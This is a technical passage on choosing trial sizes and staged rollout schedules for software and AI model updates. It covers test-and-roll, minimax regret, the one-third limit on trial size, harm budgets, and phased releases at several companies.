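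Feit and Berman couldn't do this for display advertising, because the paper that reported the five experiments they used gave average sales only for people who had not seen the advertisement. These averages ranged from $4.86 to $17.62, and they set σ to $4.40, the estimated spread between campaigns. A σ of that size implies that advertising typically raises or lowers sales by about $5 a person, when average sales are only about $10. The advertisements cost about 9 cents a person.

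The small test depends on this assumption. If σ were 19 cents, the same as the difference in the power calculation, the formula would give about 129,000 people per arm instead of 11,391. In that case, a test with 11,391 per arm would lead the company to the wrong choice 44% of the time. The test-and-roll design would use more than a quarter of the population, though the power calculation would still require far more people than the population contains. Feit and Berman also try a more cautious σ, which raises the size to 18,486, but that σ comes from the same spread between campaigns.

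A σ borrowed from another company could also be badly wrong, so a company can't safely use the σ from the 2,101 website tests just because both outcomes average near 70%. At Microsoft's search engine Bing, measured effects on the share of successful searches had a standard deviation of only 0.063% of the existing rate. If the effects of updates in the 10-million-user example varied that little, σ would be at most about 0.0003, and the formula would put at least 1.2 million users in each arm.

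### When the old version is better known

The equal-arms formula assumes the company knows as little about the old version as about the new one. Normally it knows much more about the old one, which it has been running for months. Feit and Berman show that the new version should then get the larger arm.

In Feit and Berman's solution, when the two versions have the same prior mean and the same s, the best trial gives both versions the same total of trial users plus the number of users the prior is worth. In the example, if σ is 0.01 for the new version and 0.002 for the old one, the prior is worth 2,100 users for the new version and 52,500 for the old. The best trial then has about 99,700 users on the new version and 49,300 on the old.

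If N is small enough (below about 2.6 million users with these priors), the solution puts nobody in the old version's arm. The company would then give everyone in the trial the new version and compare the results with what it already believes about the old one. This is risky in a live service because a holiday or a change in who uses the product can shift outcomes between the old data and the new, and the formula doesn't account for this risk.

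A company may also expect one version to be better. *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* works through a vaccine trial in Navajo children, where the population is 108,000 children over 20 years. The prior favours the vaccine over the placebo, and the best design gives the vaccine to 3,162 children and the placebo to 1,585. When the prior strongly favours a treatment and trials are expensive, the best decision may be to run no trial. In an example in *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial*, the best decision for populations of under about 3,000 is to approve the new treatment on prior belief alone.

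Staged rollouts also differ from Feit and Berman's model in that users outside the trial keep using the old version until the company decides. These users provide extra data on the old version, but they lose by waiting if the update is better. Jobjörnsson and Christensen analyse a medical version of this problem, in which patients outside the trial receive the standard treatment while it runs.

### Fat-tailed effects

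A normal prior makes very large effects extremely rare. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, study the case where most changes do almost nothing and a few have very large effects. In their model, a company has many ideas and a limited number of users to test them on, and it can adopt every idea that works. They leave out losses during the tests because the gains afterwards are so much larger.

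In this model, the chance that an idea's effect exceeds some large value x falls roughly like x^(−α), so a smaller α means fatter tails. The best strategy changes at α = 3. *A/B Testing*, a 2018 draft by Azevedo and colleagues, gives an informal argument for that number. A small test with n users can only reliably detect effects several times larger than its standard error, which shrinks like 1/√n. The total value of all effects above that threshold is proportional to n^((α − 1)/2).

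If α is below 3, the exponent is below 1 and the first users in each test are the most valuable, so the company should test every idea on a small sample. If α is above 3, a tiny test is nearly worthless because it won't change the company's decision, so when users are scarce, the company should pick a few ideas and test them on large samples.

Azevedo and colleagues estimated α from 1,466 tests at Bing, which averaged 19 million users each. Half of the measured effects on successful searches lay within a range of 0.036%, while the largest was 1.5%. The estimated α was 1.15, far below 3. They calculated that testing 20% more ideas, with fewer users on each, would raise the total gain by about 18%. But for two measures of long-run use, α was around 4, so the argument for small tests does not hold for them. Azevedo and colleagues also warn against applying the Bing results to smaller or newer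 products.

When a company has only one update to test and counts the losses in both stages, fat tails can instead make the best trial larger. Suppose that in the running example nine updates out of ten come from a prior with σ at 0.002 and the tenth from one with σ at 0.03. The overall spread is almost the same as with a single σ of 0.01, but the best trial now has about 185,000 users per arm instead of 70,900, because most pairs of versions are nearly equal and hard to tell apart. Keeping 70,900 users per arm would raise expected regret from about 2,200 good weeks to 2,800. A small first stage would still catch most of the very large effects, if they affect the outcome the company measures.

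### Choosing a version after the test

Once the results are in, the company needs a threshold for adopting the update. In *Getting the Most Out of A/B Tests Using the Asymptotic Minimax-Regret Criteria*, Joo and Chiong (2025) derive a threshold of zero for large samples without using a prior, which gives the empirical success rule again. A proof in *Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized Experiments* (2024) shows that this follows from symmetry. The company's worst case is rejecting a beneficial update too often if the threshold is above zero, and accepting a harmful one too often if it is below. Moving the threshold to zero reduces the larger of the two losses. Joo and Chiong tested the rule in simulations and on data from a mobile game company, and report that it chose well and raised revenue.

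A company with a prior may want a different threshold. If its past updates have usually made things worse, a slightly positive result is more likely to be luck. Suppose the company expects an update to lower the share of good weeks by half a point, give or take one point. With 1,000 users per arm, it should adopt the update only if the measured improvement exceeds 2.1 points. With 70,900 per arm, the threshold falls to 0.03 points, practically the same as Joo and Chiong's rule.

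*The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) compares three approaches for a firm with 1,000 business units. The firm expects a new idea to cut revenue by 5%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and a test on all its units would cost 1% of revenue. The best Bayesian design tests 110 units and raises expected revenue by 0.16% after the cost of the test. The minimax-regret design, with a threshold of zero, tests 187 units and gains 0.11%. A power calculation followed by a significance test uses 890 units and loses 0.54%. The example favours the Bayesian design because the firm's prior is correct, but the minimax-regret design still achieves about two thirds of the Bayesian gain without using a prior.

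## Kawato and Sakaguchi's limit: never more than a third

The firm with 1,000 business units could use minimax regret without a prior because each tested unit cost it a fixed amount. In a test-and-roll trial, the loss per user depends on the treatment effect, which the company doesn't know. Kawato and Sakaguchi show that minimax regret then gives no answer unless the company can put upper limits on both the size of the effect and the amount of noise. They also prove that including more than a third of the population in a trial with two equal arms is a mistake whatever the truth is.

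### Why minimax regret alone gives no answer

The regret of a trial with m users is m|τ|/2 + (N − m)|τ|e, where e is the chance of picking the worse version. This is at least m|τ|/2, so if the company sets no limit on |τ|, the largest possible regret is infinite for every m, even if the company knows how much outcomes vary between users. Comparing largest possible regrets therefore gives no reason to prefer a trial of two users to a trial of two million, or the reverse.

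Now suppose the company knows that |τ| is at most τ̄ but knows nothing about the noise. Under the empirical success rule, e is never more than 1/2, so

regret ≤ m|τ|/2 + (N − m)|τ|/2 = N|τ|/2 ≤ Nτ̄/2.

Regret gets arbitrarily close to Nτ̄/2 when |τ| equals τ̄ and outcomes vary so much that the trial is barely better than a coin toss. Nτ̄/2 doesn't depend on m, so every trial size again has the same worst-case regret.

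In an earlier draft, Kawato and Sakaguchi also tried dividing regret by the best achievable welfare. For a yes-or-no outcome, the worst case is then a pair of versions where one never succeeds and the other almost never does. The best achievable welfare is N|τ|, and the trial will probably produce no successes, so e is close to 1/2. The ratio is therefore about 1/2 whatever the trial size.

Ordinary minimax regret does give an answer for yes-or-no outcomes, because τ can't exceed 1 and V, the sum of the two arms' outcome variances, can't exceed 0.5. For 10 million users the answer is about 23,000. But that number comes from guarding against the case where every user has a good week with one version and none do with the other. The earlier draft calls trials sized this way implausibly small.

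### How much the answer depends on the bound

The company can rule out such worlds by choosing a smaller τ̄, but the trial size then depends heavily on the value it picks. Kawato and Sakaguchi illustrate this with outcomes that have a standard deviation of 2 in one arm and 4 in the other. Their table gives the total trial size that minimises the largest regret over all effects up to τ̄.

| Population (N) | Effects up to 1 (τ̄ = 1) | Effects up to 3 (τ̄ = 3) | Effects up to 10 (τ̄ = 10) |
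| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 50 | 30 | 12 |
| 500 | 100 | 56 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 180 | 86 | 36 |
| 5,000 | 534 | 244 | 106 |

A planner who fears larger effects should run a smaller trial, because a trial can do harm in two ways. If the effect is large, the trial will detect it, but half the people in the trial suffer a large loss in the meantime. If the effect is small, the trial may lead the planner to choose the worse version for everyone else. Raising τ̄ increases the first harm and leaves the second almost unchanged, so the best trial size is smaller.

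Setting the two dangers equal gives a rough formula for the trial size, which is not from Kawato and Sakaguchi's paper. When |τ| equals τ̄ and the trial almost always detects it, regret is about mτ̄/2. For smaller effects, the main danger is the risk at rollout,

(N − m)|τ|Φ(−|τ|√(m/2V)).

The melanoma calculation used the fact that xΦ(−x) is never more than about 0.17. Here x is |τ|√(m/2V), so the risk at rollout is at most 0.17(N − m)√(2V/m), or roughly 0.17N√(2V/m) when m is much smaller than N. Setting this equal to mτ̄/2 and solving for m gives

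m ≈ (0.34N√(2V)/τ̄)^(2/3).

For N = 500, the formula gives 105, 50 and 23, compared with 100, 56 and 24 in the table. It comes within 10% of every entry except the top left of the 12, where it gives 57 instead of 50. A trial of 50 people picks the worse version 13% of the time even when the effect is as large as τ̄ allows, so we can't assume it almost always detects such an effect.

For the company with 10 million users, the formula gives these trial sizes:

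| Largest effect considered (τ̄) | Users in the trial | Share of all users | Largest regret, good weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percentage point | 460,000 | 4.6% | 2,400 |
| 5 points | 157,000 | 1.6% | 4,000 |
| 50 points | 34,000 | 0.3% | 8,500 |

The trial in the top row is more than five times as large as the 84,000 that is best when the difference is known to be one point. It has to be larger because it also guards against differences of about a tenth of a point, which are much harder to detect.

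Setting τ̄ too low is riskier than setting it too high. If the company assumes a limit of one point and the update turns out to be 50 points worse, users lose 115,000 good weeks in the trial alone. If it assumes 50 points when no effect could exceed one point, its largest regret is about 8,500 instead of 2,400. In practice a company would notice a 50-point drop well before the trial ended, which is one reason to test in several stages.

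Under this formula the trial grows with N^(2/3), whereas Feit and Berman's prior-based trial grows with √N. If the number of users quadruples, the trial becomes about 2.5 times as large under this formula and twice as large under theirs. Feit and Berman average the loss after rollout over likely effects, so their expected loss is proportional to 1/m. A minimax planner prepares for the most damaging effect, however improbable, and that loss falls only in proportion to 1/√m.

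### Why the limit is a third

The company can avoid choosing τ̄ if it asks only whether adding one more user to the trial is worthwhile. The extra user has a 50% chance of getting the worse version, an expected loss of |τ|/2. But that user no longer faces the risk of a wrong choice at rollout, an expected gain of |τ|e, and the additional data make a wrong choice less likely for everyone still outside the trial.

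Kawato and Sakaguchi divide the benefit by the cost. Let x = ρ√(m/2), where ρ is the signal-to-noise ratio, so that e = Φ(−x). Let φ(x) be the height of the standard normal curve at x, and let k = (N − m)/m be the number of people outside the trial for each person in it. Differentiating the regret formula with respect to m gives

benefit/cost = 2Φ(−x) + kxφ(x).

Regret falls as the trial grows while this ratio is above 1, and rises once it is below 1.

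When x is 0, the ratio is exactly 1. As x increases from 0, its slope is

φ(x)(k − 2 − kx²).

If k is 2 or less, this slope is negative for every positive x, so the ratio is below 1 whenever the versions differ at all. When k is 2, two people are outside the trial for every one inside it, so m = N/3. Therefore, once a third of the population is in the trial, adding anyone else increases regret, regardless of the size of the effect or how noisy the outcomes are.

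If m is below N/3, then k is above 2 and the slope is positive at first. The ratio is therefore above 1 when the signal is faint enough, and a slightly larger trial would have been better. Without more information, the limit can't be lower than N/3.

The one-third limit comes from the case where the signal is so faint that a decision based on the trial is barely better than a coin toss. This small improvement grows in proportion to √m, and the N − m people outside the trial benefit from it, so the total benefit is proportional to (N − m)√m, which is largest at m = N/3. With a stronger signal, the company learns faster and the best trial is smaller.

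The number itself is much older than the proof. Sugimura (1968), in *Optimum Designs for Selecting One of Two Treatments*, restates an earlier formula in which each arm gets a share of the population equal to

1/(3 + √(9 + 4R)).

In Feit and Berman's notation, R is N(σ/s)². This formula is equivalent to theirs but was published 50 years earlier. As the expected difference between the treatments shrinks, R approaches 0 and each arm's share approaches one sixth, so the two arms together take a third. Sugimura also considers a trial in which doctors already know the old treatment's average and give every trial patient the new one. The largest share is again a third. Both results rely on a prior, whereas Kawato and Sakaguchi's proof assumes only that the measured difference is normally distributed.

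The limit rules out some designs that companies might use. For the company with 100,000 users in the running example, the power calculation put 66,000 in the trial. If the versions differ by one point, that trial loses about 330 good weeks, whereas a trial of a third of the users loses about 180. The smaller trial would also be better at any other effect size. Feit and Berman's power calculation for websites is over the limit too, with 36,936 of 100,000 visitors in the test.

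### Admissible sizes

A trial size m is admissible if no other size does at least as well for every possible effect and level of noise, and better for some. Kawato and Sakaguchi prove that the admissible sizes are exactly those up to and including N/3, treating m as a continuous number.

Sizes above N/3 are inadmissible because N/3 always has lower regret. Every size up to N/3 is admissible. Of any two such sizes, the larger has lower regret when the signal is very faint, because (N − m)√m rises with m up to N/3. The smaller has lower regret when the signal is very strong, because both trials almost always identify the better version and the smaller one exposes fewer people. A size above N/3 also has higher regret than a smaller one when the signal is very strong, so it doesn't make the smaller size inadmissible either.

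N/3 is therefore an upper limit and a poor default. Almost any smaller trial, even one of a few hundred people, is a sensible choice for some effect. For 10 million users, the table compares the best trial size for a known difference with a trial of 3.3 million.

| True difference | Best trial size | Regret at the best size, good weeks | Regret with N/3 in the trial, good weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
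| 0.01 points | 3,300,000 | 450 | 450 |
| 0.1 points | 1,860,000 | 1,490 | 1,820 |
| 1 point | 84,000 | 500 | 16,700 |
| 5 points | 5,400 | 150 | 83,300 |

In the top row, N/3 is almost ideal, but the company gains very little from running the trial, because tossing a coin instead would lose only 500 good weeks on average. In the bottom row, a trial of N/3 loses more than 500 times as much as necessary. Kawato and Sakaguchi describe N/3 as a conservative choice that guards against testing too few people. It does reduce the risk of picking the wrong version, but half the people in the trial use the worse one.

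### Narrowing the range

A company that knows something about ρ can rule out more sizes. Each value of ρ has one best trial size, which gets smaller as ρ gets larger. If ρ lies between a lower and an upper limit, any trial smaller than the best size at the upper limit is too small for every ρ in the range, and any trial larger than the best size at the lower limit is too large for every ρ in the range. Kawato and Sakaguchi show that all sizes in between remain admissible.

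In their example, N is 20,000 and ρ is between 0.05 and 0.20. For a good-week rate near 70%, those values of ρ correspond to differences of about 3 to 13 percentage points. The admissible sizes then run from 402 to 2,622, but would run up to 6,667 without the limits on ρ.

For the company with 10 million users, differences from a tenth of a point to five points give trial sizes from 5,400 to 1.86 million, a range too wide to help much in choosing one. The lower limit on ρ is also hard to defend, because an update may well make almost no difference. The company could instead ignore differences too small to matter, as Manski and Tetenov do with ε. If the difference is less than a tenth of a point, the company can't lose more than 5,000 good weeks, however badly it chooses the trial size. If that loss is acceptable, the company can treat 1.86 million as its upper limit.

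Limits on ρ still don't determine a single best size. To choose within the range, the company needs a prior, a τ̄ or some other reason to care more about one part of that range.

Kawato and Sakaguchi also ran simulations based on a randomised experiment under the Job Training Partnership Act, which funded training for disadvantaged workers in the United States. They treated the experiment's estimated effect and variances as true and found that the trial size with the lowest regret was close to N/3. Larger trials led to the worse choice less often but had higher total regret, because they left fewer people to benefit from the better one.

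That agreement holds only when the signal is weak for the size of the population. Under the normal approximation, the best trial size is within 10% of N/3 only if even a trial of that size picks the worse option at least a quarter of the time. The simulation therefore supports large trials for small programmes with noisy outcomes. It gives a company with 10 million users little reason to test on a third of them, unless the difference it is looking for is extremely small.

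### Targeting and rare outcomes

After a trial, a company may not want to give everyone the same version. It could estimate the effect separately for different kinds of user and give each kind the version that seems better for them. Kawato and Sakaguchi show that the limit then depends on how quickly those estimates improve. If their standard error shrinks in proportion to m^(−α), the largest admissible trial is

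αN/(1 + α).

The faint-signal argument gives the same result, since (N − m)m^α is largest at that size. With a few fixed groups, α is 1/2 and the limit is still N/3. With more flexible methods, which estimate the effect for each individual, each extra trial user usually improves the estimates by less, so the limit is lower. If α is 1/4, it falls to N/5.

Targeting can lower the limit, but it can also make the best trial much larger. Suppose the 10 million users are divided equally among 50 languages and the company chooses a version for each language separately. If the versions differ by one point in every language, but which one is better varies by language, the best trial has about 26,900 users per language, or 1.3 million in total. A trial to choose one version for everyone would need only 84,000 users, but many users would then get the wrong version for their language.

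Very rare outcomes raise the limit. In the earlier draft, Kawato and Sakaguchi consider an outcome that never occurs under one version and almost never occurs under the other. A single case in the trial shows which version is better, and if there are no cases, the company chooses at random. The chance of seeing a case grows in proportion to m instead of √m. The benefit is therefore proportional to (N − m)m, which is largest when half the population is in the trial.

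The limit comes close to a half only when the outcome would affect less than about one person even if everybody used the riskier version. A harm that affects one user in 100,000 would reach 100 of the 10 million users after a full release, and the best single trial has about 770,000 users. For yes-or-no outcomes, the earlier draft also calculates the limit without the normal approximation, considering only differences of at least one percentage point. The limit is then 45% of the population when N is 200 and 31% when N is 10,000.

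### Three or more versions

When a company tests three or more versions in arms of equal size, the result depends on whether outcomes vary equally under all of them. If they do, the limit still exists but is higher than N/3. Kawato and Sakaguchi give it as βN/(1 + β), where β depends only on the number of versions. For two versions, β is 1/2, which gives N/3 again. For three, the bounds in their proof put the limit between 33% and 43% of the population.

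If the variances may differ, even slightly, no limit below N holds. Suppose versions A and B are equally good, version C is very slightly worse, and outcomes under C have twice the standard deviation of outcomes under A or B. A third of the people in the trial get C. But C's average in the trial is the noisiest, so it comes out highest about 40% of the time, and the company then gives C to everyone else.

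People outside the trial are therefore more likely to get the worst version than people inside it, and regret keeps falling as the trial includes more of the population. This can't happen with two versions, because noise in either average is as likely to favour one version as the other. Kawato and Sakaguchi show that limiting the variances and the differences between versions doesn't restore a useful upper limit on trial size. Every trial size is admissible as long as the variances can be unequal.

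The problem arises because the empirical success rule ignores how noisy each version's average is. This should matter little when the outcome is good weeks, because versions with nearly equal success rates also have nearly equal variances. It is a greater concern for a company comparing three versions by how much users spend, since one version may attract a few very heavy spenders. The company could require a noisier version to win by some margin before releasing it to everyone, though Kawato and Sakaguchi's results don't cover that rule.

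## Phased software release: several stages and a limit on total harm

A single trial has the same size whether the update is slightly worse or disastrous. In the example with 10 million users, Feit and Berman's formula gives a test group of about 70,900. If the update were 50 points worse, that group would lose more than 35,000 good weeks, although a few hundred users would have revealed the problem. By releasing in stages, the company can start with a group small enough to limit the harm in the worst case, then enlarge it once the results rule that case out.

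### Fixed schedules

The simplest approach is to choose the stages in advance. Apple's *Release a version update in phases* describes a seven-day schedule for app developers. On the first day, a random 1% of users with automatic updates get the new version. The share then rises daily to 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%. Developers can pause the release for up to 30 days in total. Anyone can download the update manually at any time, so the early percentages don't strictly limit how many people get it. Google offers staged rollouts in its own app store and advises developers to watch crash reports and user feedback closely during them.

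Adding up Apple's daily percentages shows how much harm a bad update does before the developer withdraws it. Withdrawing it after day three limits the total to 8% of the harm all users would suffer in one day, while withdrawing it after day six raises the total to 88%. If the update is good, the people waiting for it lose as much in total as if everyone had waited 5.1 days.

At Microsoft Office, an update has to meet a standard before it moves to the next group of users, or ring. Xia and colleagues recommend a randomised comparison in every ring, with standards that get stricter as the rings grow.

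| Ring | Users | Duration | Standard for moving on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dogfood (developers and employee volunteers) | Under 100 to several hundred | Days to a week | People use the feature, and no bug worsens a key measure by more than about 10% |
| Internal (other employees) | Hundreds to thousands | Up to a week | The same limit on bugs, and no fall in use of the product |
| Insiders (outside volunteers) | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | The feature's own measures improve and nothing else gets worse |
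| Production (the public) | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | Overall or feature-specific measures improve, possibly with some trade-offs |

The early standard is loose because the early rings are small. In the dogfood ring, it takes seven days to detect a 10% change in a typical crash measure. A second week brings in only about 20% more users and lowers the detectable change to about 8%.

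Small rings are still enough to detect many changes. Among hundreds of Office rollouts in 2018, 35% of those in the first two rings showed a statistically significant change in a basic measure such as crashes, and in 79% of these cases the change appeared within three days. Some of these changes were probably due to chance, since each rollout was checked on several measures, though Xia and colleagues used a strict 1% threshold for significance.

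A small stage can do more harm than a large one if it runs for much longer. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, report that experiments at LinkedIn took four stages on average, each lasting about six days, and that teams spent almost as long at 5% of users as at 50%. They give the example of a change that cuts revenue by 1%. Running it for two weeks with 10% of users loses as much money as 1.4 days with all users, while running it for two days with 50% loses as much as one day with all users. The two-week test is also too weak to detect the loss.

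The variance of the comparison is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of users on the new version. This is 11.1 at 10% and 4 at 50%. Waiting longer helps much less than adding users, and at LinkedIn the benefit of waiting shrinks sharply after one week.

Xu and colleagues therefore advise teams to use the stages below 50% only to check for danger, and to move to 50% as soon as the risk looks small. They recommend staying there for at least a week, because a one-day test gives too much weight to heavy users and because reactions to a new design can fade.

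### A budget for harm

To decide whether the risk is small enough, the company can set a harm budget in advance, which is a definite limit on the total loss a rollout may cause before the company stops it. Suppose the company will accept a loss of 5,000 good outcomes and believes that the update can't reduce good outcomes by more than 0.5 per user on average. It can then give the update to 10,000 users at first, because the loss in the worst case would be 5,000, which is within the budget.

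Suppose the results show that the loss is at most 0.05 per user. The first 10,000 users have lost at most 500 good outcomes, and the 4,500 left under the limit are enough to cover another 90,000 users. A comparison group of 10,000 is large enough to make such a finding realistic. If outcomes vary as in the good-weeks example, the measured difference has a standard error of about 0.0065, so a measured loss below about 0.03 would rule out a true loss of 0.05 with high confidence.

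In practice the company never knows the upper limit on the loss for certain. *Balance Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) uses a probabilistic limit instead. The company chooses a budget B and a small probability δ, and at each stage an algorithm admits as many users as it can while keeping the chance of losing more than B over the whole release at or below δ.

In their model, a new group of users arrives at each stage. At most half of them get the new version and the rest serve as the comparison group. Outcomes under each version follow a normal distribution with an unknown average, and the company starts with a normal prior for each average. A user's loss is the outcome they would have had on the old version minus the outcome they actually had. Nobody can observe the first of these, so the algorithm estimates it from the comparison group. At each stage, it then takes these steps:

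1. It assigns the stage a share of the permitted risk. If Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on are the chances allowed at each stage, then (1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂)... must be at least 1 − δ. With ten equal stages and δ at 5%, each stage gets about 0.51%.
2. It updates the estimates of both averages, using all the data so far.
3. For any number m of new users, it predicts the total loss since the release began, including the loss to those m users. The prediction is a normal distribution with mean L(m) and standard deviation S(m).
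4. It chooses the largest m that satisfies L(m) + zS(m) ≤ B, where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability Δ. For a probability of 0.51%, z is about 2.57.

Setting the two sides equal and squaring gives a quadratic equation in m, so the algorithm doesn't need to simulate rare disasters. If giving the update to half the group satisfies the condition, half the group gets it. If no number of users satisfies the condition, nobody new gets the update at that stage.

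Li and colleagues simulated ten stages with 500 users each, an outcome variance of 10, and a prior variance of 100, which is so wide that the prior carries almost no information. With a budget of 500 and δ at 5%, the formula admits only 13 users at the first stage, because under that prior the update could plausibly make each of them worse off by 36.

Suppose the update actually harms each user by 1 unit and the averages measured at each stage match the true averages. The second and third stages then admit about 140 users each, the fourth about 35, and later stages only a few. The release ends after using about two thirds of its harm budget, because the algorithm keeps the rest as a margin for uncertainty.

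Li and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations for each of several kinds of outcome, including yes-or-no and fat-tailed ones. The loss exceeded the budget in 1.2–1.5% of runs when the effect of the update was constant, well below the permitted 5%, but in 18.3% of runs when the update got worse at every stage. The algorithm predicts the next stage from earlier ones, so it keeps underestimating a harm that grows. A model rollout could have this problem if, for example, people came to rely more on a flawed model as they got used to it.

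The company can also hold back part of the budget for later stages. In the simulations, this made the release faster when the update was harmful at first and developers later improved it. Li and colleagues compared their algorithm with a real six-stage release at LinkedIn, where data scientists had chosen the schedule without an explicit budget. That schedule roughly matched the algorithm's schedule for a budget of 1,500, with a 1% chance of exceeding it and part of the budget held back at first. Li and colleagues suggest using this kind of comparison to infer the budget and risk tolerance implied by a past release.

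The guarantee is incomplete even when the effect is constant. It covers the release only until half of users have the new version, so releasing it to everyone needs a separate decision. Losses to some users can be offset by gains to others, and a harm too rare to shift the average won't trigger a stop. The algorithm also does not account for the harm of delay, though it is designed to admit users as fast as the budget allows.

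### Schedules based on time, power or risk

*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) compares three ways of setting the pace of a rollout at Uber. All three use the same sequential test, which lets the company check the results every hour without raising the overall rate of false alarms. With an ordinary significance test, each additional check would raise that rate.

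The time-based schedule raises the share of users on fixed days. The power-based schedule admits as many users as the sequential test needs to detect a chosen difference, such as 5%, with a chosen probability. If the measured difference is already larger than that, confirming it takes fewer users, so the next stage is smaller.

The risk-based schedule uses a loss limit C and a permitted chance R of exceeding it. Let d be the estimated loss per user, combining the prior and the data, and let u be the standard deviation of that estimate. With R at 10%, the total number of users on the new version can rise to

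C/(d + 1.28u),

and the next stage is that total minus the number already on it. The denominator is a cautious estimate of the loss per user. If C is 5,000 and the cautious estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the total rises from 10,000 to 100,000, which gives the same 90,000 additional users as the simple example.

This is less strict than Li and colleagues' method. It leaves out chance variation between individual users and applies the full R at every stage instead of dividing it among the stages, so the chance of exceeding the limit at some point can be higher than R.

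Zhao and colleagues took data from a harmless rollout and split the users at random into two groups, 200 times for each schedule. They repeated this with an artificial harm averaging 5%. The share of users receiving the release could rise once a day, up to 50%, and expanding it to everyone depended on statistical power.

| Schedule | Hours to detect the harm | Hours to release a harmless update fully | Average loss from the harm | Harmful runs over the loss limit |
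| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time-based (1%, 5%, 20%, 50%) | 58 | 67 | 135 | 12% |
| Time-based (1%, 10%, 20%, 50%) | 52 | 63 | 141 | 22% |
| Power-based | 54 | 60 | 124 | 14% |
| Risk-based | 44 | 52 | 127 | 12% |

The risk-based schedule was the fastest at both detecting harm and releasing a harmless update, but the average loss was similar under all four schedules. The clearest difference in safety was between the two time-based schedules, where doubling the second-day share from 5% to 10% nearly doubled the proportion of runs over the limit.

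In a second set of tests with artificial data, the slower time-based schedule was the safest. It exceeded the limit in 5% of harmful runs, compared with 10% for the risk-based schedule. The 10% figure is consistent with the risk-based rule, which permits a 10% chance of exceeding the limit so that the release can move faster. With only 200 runs per schedule, differences of two or three percentage points could be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues recommend that companies start with a time-based schedule because it is easy to run and safe enough in most cases.

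### When to stop sampling

A company can use the alarms in these schedules to decide when to withdraw a bad update. It also has to decide when it has enough evidence to choose between the versions. Adusumilli (2025), in *How to Sample and When to Stop Sampling*, derives a minimax-regret rule for this second decision, assuming that each observation has a fixed cost.

If outcomes vary equally under both versions, half of the users in the test get each one. The company multiplies the difference in average outcomes by the number of observations and stops the test when the result passes a fixed threshold. Because the two groups are the same size, the test stops when one version is ahead by a set number of good outcomes. Everyone then gets the leading version. The threshold is higher when observations cost less, outcomes vary more, or the decision affects more people.

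A fixed-size trial has to continue even if one version is far ahead halfway through. Adusumilli's rule stops the trial early when one version is far ahead and continues it when the two are close. In the worst situation for the company, the rule needs 40% fewer observations on average than a fixed-size trial with the same expected loss from wrong choices. It picks the worse version about 23% of the time in that situation, which is tolerable because the versions are then so similar that a mistake makes little difference to each person.

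Suppose that, for the company with 10 million users, each user added to the test means 0.005 fewer good weeks. The company should stop the test when one version is ahead by about 240 good weeks. If the true difference is a tenth of a point, which is close to the worst case, the test needs about 244,000 users on average, compared with about 406,000 for an equivalent fixed-size trial. If the true difference is one point, the test stops after about 48,000 users.

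A fixed cost is a poor assumption for a model rollout, because the cost per user is |τ|/2, where τ is the difference between the versions. The value 0.005 is correct only if they differ by one percentage point. Adusumilli points out that work based on Anscombe's model counts these losses. However, that work doesn't give the same simple rule.

The threshold also never changes, so a test that is tied after 200,000 users continues as if it had just started. A company with a normal prior would conclude that the versions are almost equal and stop. Early stopping, like Thompson sampling, needs results to arrive while the test is still admitting users. If every user starts in the same week, stopping early cannot reduce the number exposed. Adusumilli shows that the rule loses little when results come in batches that are small compared with the whole test.

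### Users who return every week

Test-and-roll counts each person once, but people who use an AI model come back every week. Let U be the number of users, t the length of the trial in weeks, and T the number of weeks until another model replaces both versions. All m users in the trial get the new version, and the company compares them with everyone else, who keeps the old version until the decision. As before, e is the chance of picking the worse version.

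If the new version is better, regret is

(U − m)tτ + U(T − t)τe.

If it is worse, regret is

mt|τ| + U(T − t)|τ|e.

The first term in each case is the loss during the trial, which falls on everyone outside the trial if the update is an improvement they have to wait for, and only on the people inside if it is harmful. The second term is the risk at rollout, and it now covers all U users because the final decision also applies to people in the trial.

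This removes the one-third limit. Kawato and Sakaguchi assume that half the people in the trial get the worse version, whichever version that is. Here, enlarging the trial does harm only if the update is harmful. If the difference between the versions is so small that a trial of any size is barely better than a coin toss, e is close to 1/2 and only the first term depends noticeably on m. A larger trial is then better if the update is an improvement and worse if it is harmful. No trial size is therefore at least as good as another in every case, so every size is admissible, even one that includes nearly all users.

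If an improvement and a harm of the same size are equally likely, the average loss during the trial is Ut|τ|/2, which doesn't depend on m. The company should then choose the most precise trial, with half of all users on each version. Minimax regret gives the same answer when the company assumes the same upper limit for improvements and harms, because the larger of m and U − m is smallest at U/2. This holds for any upper limit, so the company no longer has to choose τ̄ carefully. It also matches the usual practice described in *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation*, in which firms move from a small random sample to 50% of users before deciding whether to release or roll back.

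A small first stage makes sense because an update can usually worsen outcomes more than it can improve them. Suppose an update could improve outcomes by at most one percentage point, but a serious bug could lower them by 50. Ignoring wrong choices, the largest regret is (U − m)t × 0.01 for an improvement and mt × 0.5 for a harm. These are equal when m is 1/51 of U, or about 2% of users. Once the first stage has ruled out a 50-point drop, the value of m that makes them equal moves towards half of U.

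For 10 million users, the minimax-regret test size is about 196,000 people, or roughly 2%. A harm budget of 5,000 would allow only 10,000 users at first. The first number is larger because regret includes the losses of the other 9.8 million people, who may be waiting for a better version, while the harm budget doesn't. A company can reasonably prefer the smaller number if it thinks harming a user is worse than delaying an improvement, or if it can check for serious bugs within hours and expand the same day.

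### How long the model will last

The loss from waiting doesn't depend on T, but the benefit of the update does. Suppose 1% of the 10 million users try an update for one week and it is one point better. The other 9.9 million users lose 99,000 good weeks by waiting. If the model would otherwise serve everyone for 26 weeks, the improvement would add 2.6 million good weeks, so the delay loses less than 4% of the benefit. If the model lasts only four weeks, the delay loses about a quarter.

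AI companies were releasing new versions only weeks apart in late 2026, so the shorter lifetime is more relevant for many updates. LinkedIn's average ramp of four six-day stages would take more than half the life of a model that lasts six weeks.

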